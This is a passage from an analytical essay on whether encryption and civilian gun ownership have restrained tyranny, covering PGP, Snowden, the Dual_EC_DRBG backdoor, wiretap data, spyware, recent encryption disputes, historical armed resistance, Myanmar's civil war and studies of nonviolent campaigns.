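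But the activists who took the biggest legal risks were less likely to keep using PGP, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Some people who found PGP difficult belonged to groups that already used another secure tool, so giving up PGP didn't always mean giving up privacy. The sample is tiny. Still, PGP was available to anyone for 25 years and hardly anyone used it, which suggests that publishing a tool isn't enough to protect people.

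### What the Snowden documents showed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. One was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of the calls but not what anyone said. Encrypting a message doesn't hide this kind of information about it, which is called metadata.

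Other documents described how the NSA obtained foreign targets' data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. With its British counterpart, GCHQ, it also copied traffic moving between Google's data centres, which Google had not fully encrypted. Encrypting a customer's connection to Google did little to protect data that the agencies could intercept between those centres.

The agencies had also worked to weaken encryption itself. Whittaker notes that the NSA set up a programme called BULLRUN in 2000, just after the export controls loosened. Its staff sought access to data through relationships with technology companies and, when that failed, looked for ways to undermine the companies' encryption. GCHQ had a similar programme, EDGEHILL.

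The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA that NIST approved as a standard in 2006. Programs need unpredictable numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on a mathematical curve, which a program can add together or multiply by whole numbers. The standard specified two of these points, P and Q.

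1. The generator holds a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as its random output.
3. It multiplies P by s and takes its next secret number from the result.

Working back from sQ to s is too hard for any ordinary computer. But whoever chose the two points may know a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d could multiply sQ by d to get sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number and allows all its later output to be calculated. The generator holds back 16 bits each time, so the eavesdropper would first have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is quick.

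Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that such a d could exist. The NSA has never admitted having it. After the Snowden documents described attempts to influence encryption standards, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Whittaker repeats an allegation that the NSA paid the company RSA $10 million to put the weakness into its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening them.

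In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the constant Q in Juniper's version of the random number generator, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. Abelson and colleagues had warned in 1997 that secret access built for one government could be used by someone else.

The NSA's tampering with encryption standards is also evidence that well-built encryption works, since the agency would have had little reason to do it if it could already break such encryption. Snowden said that encryption works, but that the computers at either end are often so insecure that the NSA can get around it.

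A federal appeals court held in May 2015 that the law didn't authorise the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress passed a law to end it the next month. Encryption played no part in ending it. The case supports people who emphasise courts and legislatures over tools, although the court and Congress acted only after documents about the programme were leaked.

### Encryption by default

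The Snowden leaks embarrassed the technology companies, and they responded by encrypting much more. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres, and Apple and Google strengthened the encryption on phones. Websites moved to HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a site. Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the necessary certificates for free, counted HTTPS on 58% of page loads in June 2017 and 81% in early 2020. James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, complained in 2016 that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years.

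The largest single change came on 5 April 2016, when WhatsApp's founders announced in *end-to-end encryption* that the latest version of the app encrypted every call, message, photo and file by default, for more than a billion users. One of the founders, Jan Koum, had grown up in the Soviet Union and wrote that his family left partly because people there couldn't speak freely. WhatsApp's users did not have to create or publish keys, or know what a key was, because the app did all the work at which most of the participants in 1999 had failed.

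Bulk interception of content is much less useful against encrypted traffic like this, because an agency that copies everything passing through a cable gets only scrambled text and whatever metadata the services leave exposed. But WhatsApp's users got this protection because the company decided to provide it. Public mathematics made that decision possible, though fear of losing customers was probably a bigger reason for it.

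People whom encryption has saved are harder to document, because an arrest that doesn't happen leaves no record. Some of the better cases come from journalism. Snowden used PGP to contact the film-maker Laura Poitras before he left the United States, and no one stopped him before she met him in Hong Kong. In the Panama Papers investigation, which exposed the owners of offshore companies in 2016, several hundred reporters worked on leaked files for about a year without the story getting out. PGP was among their security tools, though discipline and luck must have mattered too.

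Court demands are more direct evidence. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about a Signal user. The organisation behind the app had nothing to supply except the dates when the account was opened and last connected.

Whittaker contrasts this kind of protection with the case of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who helped her daughter end a pregnancy in 2022. Meta gave the police their unencrypted Facebook messages, which became key evidence, and a court sentenced Burgess to two years in prison. Burgess broke an older Nebraska law, and the events came before the Supreme Court's decision that year to let states ban abortion, although Whittaker presents the prosecution as a result of that decision. Her point about the messages still holds, because Meta would have had no readable copy to hand over if Facebook had encrypted them end to end.

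### How often encryption defeats an American wiretap

American courts publish the best regular count of how often encryption hinders the police. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised that year. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them and could not decipher the messages in 486 of those.

The law firm Zuckerman says that encryption was effectively a non-issue for wiretaps as recently as 2010. In 2015, according to The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016), state investigators encountered encryption in seven cases and federal investigators in six, out of 4,148 wiretaps. That is about one in 300, compared with three in ten in 2025. Officials warned in the 1990s that encryption would defeat wiretaps, and this came true about twenty years later.

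The count is rough, and some of its flaws understate the problem. Amy Hess, an FBI official, objected in The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015) that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption don't seek a wiretap, so those cases are never counted. The courts had received no report from the prosecutor for 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. Zuckerman adds that the categories on the reporting forms overlap and that prosecutors interpret them differently.

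Counts of encrypted wiretaps could also overstate how much encryption hinders investigations. A wiretap can still pick up ordinary phone calls when some messages are encrypted, so an undeciphered message doesn't mean the investigation failed. By the end of 2025, that year's wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests, 3% more than the year before, although judges had authorised 24% fewer taps.

The number of wiretaps has fallen by 58% since 2015, but two agencies attribute their recent declines to causes other than encryption. Much of the latest drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which says it cleared a backlog of cases in 2024 and then returned to normal. The Department of Homeland Security's investigators blamed government shutdowns, staff losses and changed priorities for their decline.

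The surveillance counted in these reports is also a kind that few people would call tyranny. A judge approved every wiretap, and 83% of the applications in 2025 involved drugs. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains that the reports exclude interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs spying on foreign targets from inside the United States. The figures are therefore good evidence that encryption now hinders lawful policing, but they provide very little evidence about whether it has restrained the NSA.

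### Hacking, blocking and coercion

A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so anyone who controls the phone can read the message. Many governments have bought spyware for this purpose. The most notorious is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which can copy messages, turn on the microphone and track the phone's location.

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent the link, unopened, to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that opening it would have installed the spyware Pegasus through three previously unknown flaws in the iPhone's software. The authorities arrested Mansoor the following year, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

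In 2019 attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to target about 1,400 phones with Pegasus spyware, including those of journalists and activists. They could take over a phone by calling it, sometimes without the owner answering, so they didn't need to break the app's encryption.

Spyware is a poor replacement for mass surveillance because a government has to choose each target, pay for the attack and risk exposing the flaw it depends on. If encryption has forced some states to switch from collecting everyone's messages to hacking selected phones, it has restrained them, although spyware is still terrible for the people they target, such as Mansoor.

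A state that controls the network can also ban encrypted apps. China blocks WhatsApp and Signal, and most people there use WeChat, which has no end-to-end encryption. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a data centre run by a state-owned company and stored the keys in China. In 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. Police in Xinjiang, where China has detained vast numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, have checked people's phones in the street and made residents install software that searches for forbidden files.

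Russia was slower and less competent. A 2016 law required messaging services to help the security service decrypt messages. Telegram refused, and Russia tried to block it for two years before giving up in 2020. In August 2025 the authorities restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September every new phone sold had to come with Max, a state-backed messenger.

The Russian and Chinese governments have kept strong encryption from most people without having to break it. A determined citizen of either country can still get an encrypted app, but it is of little use if her friends don't have it, and having it may attract the attention of the police.

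### Rogaway on who gains from cryptography

In December 2015, Phillip Rogaway told fellow cryptographers at a conference that mass surveillance was a failure of their field. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) argues that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what, and that it can favour the weak or the strong depending on how people build it into a system.

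A company that streams an encrypted film to a device whose key the customer can't reach is using encryption to strengthen its own position, and key escrow strengthens the government's. Rogaway also discusses identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as her public key. Nobody has to look up a key, but a central authority issues all the private keys and could therefore read everyone's messages.

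He thinks that ordinary encryption tends to help ordinary people. It needs no expensive equipment and is easy to share, and anyone who tries to make it serve the powerful has to work at it and may fail, as the promoters of the Clipper chip did. Large AI models are expensive to run, so his optimism about encryption only partly applies to them.

If encryption favours the public, its failure to curb surveillance needs explaining. Rogaway blames the problems his fellow cryptographers chose to work on. In 1981 David Chaum showed how to hide who was writing to whom, using what he called a mix network. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption, one for each of a series of relays. Each relay removes a layer, waits for a batch of messages to collect, shuffles them and sends them on. Someone watching the whole network should be unable to match senders with recipients.

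Mainstream cryptographers largely left this work to others. Rogaway compared the ten most-cited papers that build on Chaum's article with the ten most-cited that build on an equally influential article about the theory of encryption. The two groups had appeared in entirely different journals and conferences. An NSA employee who attended a leading cryptography conference in 1992 was pleased by the lack of threatening work, reporting, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

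Rogaway worries about metadata because he cares more about dissent than about individual embarrassment. He quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who said that "we kill people based on metadata". He also recalls the activists who burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and exposed the bureau's spying on political groups. He thinks the authorities would catch such activists quickly today, and that the activists, knowing this, would never try.

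He spoke four months before WhatsApp's announcement, so his complaint that ordinary people lacked "even a modicum" of privacy in their communications is out of date for message content, though it holds up better for metadata. WhatsApp's 2016 promise that nobody else could read its users' messages did not cover whom they were writing to.

### Whittaker on "crypto wars 2.0"

People who defend encryption often call the recent attempts to weaken it "crypto wars 2.0". Whittaker has used the phrase but now thinks it is inaccurate because the present situation is worse. In the 1990s, the state wanted access to private conversations. Since then, some of the world's largest companies have built their businesses on recording what people do, and the state can ask for the records.

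She traces this to a choice the Clinton administration made during the dispute over encryption. Its 1997 plan for internet commerce endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on surveillance by private companies. Other ways to pay for online services, such as subscriptions and public funding, were being discussed at the time, and several of the government's own advisers warned about privacy. In her view, the legacy of the crypto wars was therefore "to trade privacy for encryption".

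Whittaker doesn't regret that strong encryption became legal. She thinks a government-approved cipher with a backdoor would have been worse for commerce and would have escaped public scrutiny. But she criticizes campaigners for treating encryption as the goal and the government as the only danger, which left companies to decide who got privacy. Even the improvements after 2013 depended on the companies' goodwill. Whittaker has an interest in this criticism because she runs a non-profit that competes with their messaging services, but the Nebraska case and the long neglect of PGP both support it.

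Her argument is a warning for advocates of open weights, who could win the legal right to download any model while nearly everyone still confides in an assistant that runs on an advertising company's servers.

### New demands in Britain and the European Union

Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read most of the data stored in iCloud. In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep a means of accessing customers' encrypted data. Apple responded that February by withdrawing the feature from British customers. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, challenged the order in March, as Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* explains.

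For almost two years, officials would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance, rejected that policy on 19 November 2026. It stated that the government had given Apple a "technical capability notice", according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). *Apple lodges fresh legal challenge over UK data access order* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Apple had filed a new complaint by August. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027 and that customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on.

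Britain put pressure on one company, and millions of people lost the option of a backup that only they could open. The government did not have to break any encryption or ban any program. British customers can still encrypt their files with free software before uploading them, but very few will. End-to-end encryption prevents a government from getting users' content through a company only as long as the company keeps offering that encryption.

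In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to detect images of child sexual abuse and attempts to groom children. Since an encrypted service can't read its users' messages, its app would have to check them on the sender's phone before encrypting them.

Supporters could point out that this technically leaves the encryption intact. Several of the specialists who had criticised key recovery in 1997 argued in 2021 that a phone able to search for one kind of picture can search for others, and that users could not know what was on the list. Their objection is persuasive, since a government could add a protest leaflet to the list as easily as a photograph of abuse. The case for scanning is also serious, because end-to-end encryption hides images of abuse from the companies that used to report them.

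In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that the law should exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. Member states' governments argued for another two years, and in November 2025 they agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. After a long public campaign, politicians in the Parliament and several national governments prevented a law requiring such scanning, which programmers had no means of doing.

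### Weaknesses in the mathematics

These ways around encryption do not break the ciphers, and the argument from encryption rests on the assumption that the ciphers will stay unbroken. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

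A milder warning had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used the company's Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people already rely on.

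Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA called for the move to post-quantum methods to speed up immediately, and that eight large technology companies supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to convert their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

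Secrecy gives defenders time, but it departs from the open testing that made published ciphers trustworthy. Two companies and at least one government now know details of weaknesses in internet encryption that the public doesn't. An advocate of open weights might well object to that, but if the models had been open, anyone could have used them to look for the same weaknesses before repairs began. Anthropic says both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

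Software updates can replace a weak cipher, but they can't protect messages somebody has already recorded. The joint statement doesn't say whether the weaknesses would let anyone read stored traffic. If they would, an intelligence agency that has kept a dissident's encrypted messages for years could one day read them, even if she did everything right when she sent them.

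## Whether armed citizens have prevented tyranny

If an armed public deters a ruler from seizing power, there is no coup to study, and the country looks the same as one whose rulers never wanted to seize power. People who say that private guns have kept Americans free and people who say the guns made no difference are both making claims about what would have happened without the guns.

Comparing countries doesn't solve this. The link between gun ownership and freedom is weak, and even a strong link would prove little about whether guns protect freedom. Free countries may let people own guns because their governments have little to fear from armed citizens.

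### Gun ownership and freedom

The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimates how many guns civilians hold, legally or not. The table shows some of its estimates for 2017 beside that year's ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties.

| Country | Civilian guns per 100 people | Freedom House rating |
|---|---|---|
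| United States | 120.5 | Free |
| Yemen | 52.8 | Not free |
| France | 19.6 | Free |
| Germany | 19.6 | Free |
| Iraq | 19.6 | Not free |
| Japan | 0.3 | Free |

Yemen ranked second in the world in guns per person, and Iraq tied with France and Germany. These estimates are rough where few owners register their guns, and an average doesn't show who holds them. The group's 2007 survey ranked Tunisia last, with about one gun per thousand people. Less than four years later, Tunisians drove out their dictator through mass protests, after the army declined to protect him.

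Reporters who visited Baghdad shortly before the 2003 invasion found gun shops operating legally and heard that most households owned a weapon, though nobody has a reliable count of guns in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Iraqis used their weapons against him in March 1991, after his defeat in Kuwait, when Shia Arabs in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled and at one point held most of the country's provinces. Saddam's best troops stayed loyal and crushed the uprising with tanks and helicopters, killing tens of thousands of people.

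Nobody came to help the rebels in the south, and Saddam ruled there for another twelve years. In the north, the United States, Britain and France sent troops and then kept Iraqi aircraft away, and the Kurds governed themselves from late 1991. The Kurds also had experienced guerrilla forces, so foreign protection was not the only difference, but those forces had been losing until that protection arrived.

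In Yemen, armed tribes kept the central government weak outside the cities for decades. This gave tribal leaders independence but did much less for anyone who disagreed with them. Ali Abdullah Saleh still ruled for 33 years. He lost power after the protests of 2011, in which many tribesmen left their rifles at home. A leading general changed sides after gunmen killed about 50 demonstrators, and neighbouring states pressed Saleh to resign. In 2014 the Houthis, an armed movement from the north, captured the capital and set up a harsher government than his.

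These two countries show that a heavily armed people can be ruled by force, though guns may still make such rule harder or more expensive.

### The American Revolution

Madison cited the British defeat as proof of what armed citizens could do, and the start of the Revolutionary War supports his claim. In April 1775 British soldiers marched to Concord, Massachusetts, to destroy the colonists' military stores. Militiamen fired on them along the road back to Boston and killed or wounded about 250. Without private arms and local militia companies, the rebellion might have ended that spring.

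Lund and Winkler's *The Second Amendment*, however, says the Revolutionary War showed Americans that they could not rely on militia for national defence, so the Constitution let the federal government keep a standing army. The two law professors disagree about modern gun control, which makes their agreement on this point somewhat more credible.

At Camden in 1780, most of the militia ran from a British bayonet charge. At Cowpens the next year, the American commander Daniel Morgan planned for this by asking his militia to fire two volleys and then withdraw behind his regular soldiers. The British mistook the withdrawal for another rout and charged into the regulars. The militia were valuable at Cowpens because Morgan had trained troops and a plan for using the militia alongside them.

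The rebels also depended on foreign help. About nine-tenths of the gunpowder they had in the first two and a half years of the war was imported or made from imported ingredients, and much of it came through France. At Yorktown in 1781, French soldiers made up a large part of the army that trapped the British, and a French fleet stopped the British from escaping by sea.

Some of the militiamen's most effective work was policing the countryside and forcing undecided neighbours to choose a side. Winkler notes that the new governments banned loyalists and slaves from having guns. A supporter of independence would call this necessary, but a loyalist or a slave would have seen the armed public as a threat.

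### Athens, Tennessee

American gun-rights advocates' favourite modern example comes from McMinn County, Tennessee, which a political machine ran in the 1940s. The machine's deputies collected a fee for each arrest, and its officials counted votes in private. In August 1946, returning Second World War veterans ran their own candidates and promised an honest count.

On election day a deputy shot and wounded a Black voter, Tom Gillespie, and other deputies carried ballot boxes into the county jail in Athens. The veterans surrounded the building, exchanged fire with the deputies for hours and then threw dynamite. The deputies surrendered before dawn, and nobody died. The veterans' candidates had won the election and took office.

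This is about as clear a success as the armed-citizenry argument has. But private gun ownership explains only part of the success, because the veterans took many of their rifles from a National Guard armoury they broke into that evening. They also had military training, a slate of candidates and an election that gave them a claim to govern. Most importantly, they were fighting a sheriff's office. The National Guard, which dynamite could not have scared off, never came to rescue the political machine. Within months, several of the veterans' leaders complained publicly that they had replaced one machine with another.

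### From Colfax to the Deacons for Defense

Black Southerners lived under tyranny in the ordinary sense of the word. They faced violence from people with private arms and also used such arms to defend themselves.

In 1873, after a disputed election in Louisiana, Black Republicans, many of them armed, occupied the courthouse at Colfax to protect the local officials they believed had won. On Easter Sunday a larger and better-armed white force attacked with a small cannon, set fire to the building and killed at least 60 Black men, perhaps 150, many after they had surrendered. Three white men died. Federal prosecutors won a few convictions, but the Supreme Court threw them out in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), ruling among other things that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal government.

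In 1874 the White League, a private army with thousands of members, defeated the police and state militia in New Orleans and seized the government buildings. It gave them up a few days later, when federal troops arrived. In Louisiana the standing army was the best protection Black voters had while armed citizens were overthrowing the elected government, although the early republicans had feared standing armies and trusted armed citizens. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Republican governments in the South, and white supremacists soon controlled the whole region. In 1898 an armed white mob drove out the elected city government of Wilmington, North Carolina. White businessmen there had bought a machine gun, while gun dealers refused to sell to Black customers.

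Armed self-defence worked better in the 1960s. Black men in Jonesboro, Louisiana, many of them veterans, founded the Deacons for Defense and Justice in 1964 to guard civil rights workers from the Ku Klux Klan. A confrontation there in 1965 is a rare case in which people saw deterrence work. According to the historian Lance Hill, police called in a fire engine to turn its hoses on student protesters, but it left after several Deacons arrived and loaded their shotguns in full view.

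That July in Bogalusa, at the other end of the state, a Deacon shot and wounded a white man who was attacking a march. The federal government, which had been slow to act, then went to court. Judges ordered the local police to protect the marchers and the Klan to stop its violence. Hill credits the Deacons with forcing the government to act, and he is probably right that the prospect of a gun battle made delay more embarrassing.

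The Deacons had about the same kinds of weapons as the men at Colfax. The largest difference was that by 1965 the federal government would side with them, at least when pushed. Their guns protected people from local terror until the federal government stepped in, but the Deacons could not have defeated the state of Louisiana.

### The German gun laws

Advocates often say that the Nazis took away Germans' guns and then their freedom. Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer who has represented gun-rights groups, gave the most careful version of this argument in a 2000 article and later in the book *Gun Control in the Third Reich*. Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, disputed much of the popular version in 2004.

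They agree on most of the legal history. After the First World War, Germany ordered civilians to hand in their guns. A 1928 law relaxed this by letting people buy and carry firearms with a permit, which the police gave only to those they judged reliable. The democratic government of the time wanted to curb political gangs, including the Nazis'. A 1931 decree let the authorities require owners to register their weapons.

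When Hitler took power in 1933, his police searched the homes of Communists, Social Democrats and Jews and confiscated the weapons they found. In March 1938 a new law made gun ownership easier for Germans the regime trusted. It removed the permit requirement for buying rifles and shotguns, lowered the minimum age from 20 to 18 and exempted many party officials. It also shut Jews out of the gun trade. That autumn the Berlin police disarmed the city's Jews and announced that they had collected 1,702 firearms. On 11 November, just after the Kristallnacht pogrom, the government banned Jews throughout Germany from having any weapons.

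Harcourt concludes that describing the Nazis as supporters of gun control in general is misleading, since they loosened the rules for most Germans and disarmed the people they meant to persecute. Halbrook answers that selective disarmament is exactly the danger. He tells the story of Alfred Flatow, a Jewish gymnast who won gold medals for Germany at the 1896 Olympics. Flatow obediently registered his guns in 1932. The police arrested him in October 1938, citing those guns, and he later died in the Theresienstadt camp.

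Halbrook is persuasive about registration. A democratic government collected the records with decent motives, and a dictatorship inherited them. Anyone designing a register today, whether of guns or of people who have downloaded an AI model, should take that risk seriously.

He is much less convincing on whether armed Jews could have stopped the Nazis. Jews were less than 1% of the population in 1933, and most other Germans either supported the persecution or did little to oppose it. Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto bravely held out for almost a month in 1943, armed mostly with pistols and homemade bombs. They delayed the Germans and killed some of them, but the Germans destroyed the ghetto.

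Austria gives a better idea of what an armed opposition might have achieved. In February 1934, members of a Social Democratic militia fought the country's new dictatorship. The group had hidden its weapons when the government banned the militia. The army stayed loyal to the government and shelled workers' apartment blocks, and the fighting ended in a few days.

Private force also helped bring Hitler to power. By 1932 the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, had around 400,000 members, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. Madison had assumed that a citizen force several times the size of the army would defend liberty.

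### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar is the most relevant recent case because its people began with few guns, obtained many and came close to winning. In February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. Soldiers shot unarmed protesters, and many young people left the cities to form People's Defence Forces.

Frontier Myanmar's *‘Hard to fight’* reports that the first resistance units in the central plains had flintlock rifles and homemade bombs. Later in 2021, some fighters went to train with ethnic armies, which had fought the central government for decades, and came back with modern rifles.

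Others printed guns. The best-known design is the FGC-9, a small semi-automatic weapon whose files anyone can download. A desktop printer makes the plastic parts, and the builder makes the barrel and other metal parts from ordinary hardware. *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar* (Primitivi, 2024) puts the cost at under $500, excluding the printer, and the building time at about two weeks. Rebels used such guns to train recruits and to raid soldiers for better weapons. They used printed guns in only a few combat operations because they preferred factory-made rifles when available.

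Ethnic armies mattered far more to the war than printed guns, which Primitivi had thought might change its course. In October 2023, three of these armies and the People's Defence Forces fighting alongside them launched an offensive that took large parts of the north and reached the edge of Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. They captured weapons and opened supply routes, and rifles became cheap.

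China then pressed two of the ethnic armies into truces with the junta. In August 2025 the United Wa State Army, whose factories supplied much of the ammunition, announced under Chinese pressure that it would stop helping the resistance. The price of an automatic rifle rose from about 10 million kyat ($2,500) to 25 million, and the price of a bullet rose from 5,000 kyat to 8,500. One unit told Frontier Myanmar that a major battle takes at least 30,000 rounds, which would cost more than $60,000 at the higher price.

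In April 2025, nearly 1,000 fighters from nine groups attacked an army base in Sagaing. They outnumbered the defenders and were close to taking the base when their ammunition ran out. "Without bullets, guns are just toys," one of them said. Printed guns have the same weakness. People can share the designs without anyone's permission, but they still depend on suppliers for ammunition, which gave China a chokepoint.

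The resistance also used cheap drones with great success for a time. According to ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, the army learned from its enemies, built its own drone force and jammed the resistance's drones.

By July 2026 the People's Defence Forces were retreating. eNCA's *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* (2026) quotes a 23-year-old commander who told AFP that they had given up ground because "we lost in politics", and who mainly blamed China. The analyst Morgan Michaels predicted that without ethnic allies the units would accept truces, turn into local warlords or "be wiped out". ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reported that state media had announced on 10 November that the army had captured a regional headquarters of the resistance and ten other bases in the south, and that nobody had challenged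 the claim.

The army hasn't won everywhere. The Arakan Army, an ethnic force that controls much of the western state of Rakhine, killed at least 100 soldiers in under two weeks during a new army offensive there in September, according to DVB's *Myanmar military launches ‘Operation 4926’ against Arakan Army in Rakhine State* (2026). DVB is a Burmese outlet long critical of the army, and the count seems to come from the Arakan Army itself. Fighting continued on several fronts at the start of December. AsiaOne's *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* (2026) reports that army attacks on a wedding venue, a residential area and a school killed nearly 80 people in the last days of November. The United Nations estimates that the war has killed at least 100,000 people.

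Ethnic armies with many thousands of soldiers did not deter Myanmar's generals from attempting a coup in 2021. An advocate could argue that the generals would have been deterred if ordinary people had also owned rifles, which is possible. A stronger argument is that armed resistance kept large areas out of the junta's hands for years after unarmed protest had failed. It did, though the fighting caused terrible suffering.

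### The study of 323 campaigns

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth tried to avoid picking cases to suit an argument by collecting every major violent and nonviolent campaign they could find between 1900 and 2006. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, their 2008 article, which they later expanded into a book, counted 323. Nearly all aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

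They compiled the list of nonviolent campaigns from histories and reference works, then asked specialists to identify missing or misjudged cases. For the list of violent campaigns, they relied mainly on an existing database of civil wars, which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classified each campaign by its main method, so a largely peaceful movement with some stone-throwing counted as nonviolent. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and visibly contributed to that result.

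Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their data could overstate how often nonviolent campaigns succeed, because a protest movement that the police crush in its first week may go unrecorded. But the data also omit small, failed armed plots, and the threshold of 1,000 deaths might exclude some armed risings that won quickly.

The study's findings on defection are more useful here than its headline result. Defection means that soldiers or police refuse orders on a large scale. A ruler needs thousands of people to put down a protest, and he can't do it if enough of them refuse. Soldiers have reason to hesitate when they face unarmed demonstrators, who may include their own relatives. If they are under fire, they have more reason to stick together, and deserting to the rebels who have been shooting at them is dangerous.

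When large-scale defections occurred, the odds that a nonviolent campaign would succeed rather than fail were about 46 times higher. The odds for violent campaigns were about twice as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Open support from a foreign state nearly tripled the odds for violent campaigns, though the evidence for this was weaker, but it had no measurable effect on nonviolent ones.

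The figure of 46 is surely imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. Soldiers also tend to abandon a government that is already falling, so some defections may result from a campaign's success more than cause it. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no statistically significant difference. Their data are therefore stronger evidence that defection matters than that nonviolent methods reliably produce it.

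The East Timorese used both armed and nonviolent resistance against Indonesia. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 it had destroyed most of the guerrilla resistance in a war that killed nearly a third of the population. From 1988 a network of students led a mostly nonviolent campaign. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession, and a British film-maker recorded the killings. The footage turned foreign opinion against Indonesia. Indonesia's dictator fell in 1998, and the East Timorese voted for independence the next year. When militias then rampaged, the guerrilla leader Xanana Gusmão ordered his remaining fighters to stay in their camps, and an Australian-led force restored order.

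### Disputes over the count

Alexei Anisin, a political scientist, thinks that two categories, violent and nonviolent, are too few. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), he added nineteenth-century campaigns and others he thought Stephan and Chenoweth had missed, and sorted them all into four groups. The success rate was 48% for campaigns that stayed nonviolent, 61% for those with unarmed violence such as rioting, 60% for those that used unarmed violence only in reaction to the state's violence, and 30% for fully violent campaigns.

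Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, welcome some of this but doubt how Anisin classified the campaigns. He put Madagascar's campaign of the early 1990s in the unarmed-violence group, although news reports mention stone-throwing at only 2% of 147 events. The three also suspect that large movements are more likely both to win and to include some rioters, so the rioting may not have helped. They object to including the nineteenth century, when rebels could get much the same rifles as soldiers. Machine guns, tanks and aircraft have since given governments an advantage that civilians can't match.

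Even if Anisin is right, his figures give the armed-citizenry argument little support. They suggest that stones and barricades may help a mass protest, but the campaigns that relied on guns still did worst.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) is a more serious challenge. It reanalysed the data behind the book and found misreported results and conclusions that changed under small, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. Crabtree and Holbein see no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones, though they found no sign that nonviolence backfires. The methods are hard to compare partly because movements choose them. A movement with millions of supporters can fill the streets, while a small or isolated one may take up arms because it has no better option, and it might have lost either way.

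The gap between the 53% success rate of unarmed campaigns and the 26% rate of armed ones may reflect who chooses to fight as much as whether fighting works. Even so, armed campaigns usually lose, and there is no good evidence that they do better than unarmed ones.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 565 finished campaigns and found almost the same success rates, 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. But fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth thinks rulers have learned to divide movements and provoke them into violence, but blames the movements more. Campaigns' average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. During the Cold War, the United States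 and the Soviet Union had supplied dozens of armed groups, which had since lost many of their patrons.

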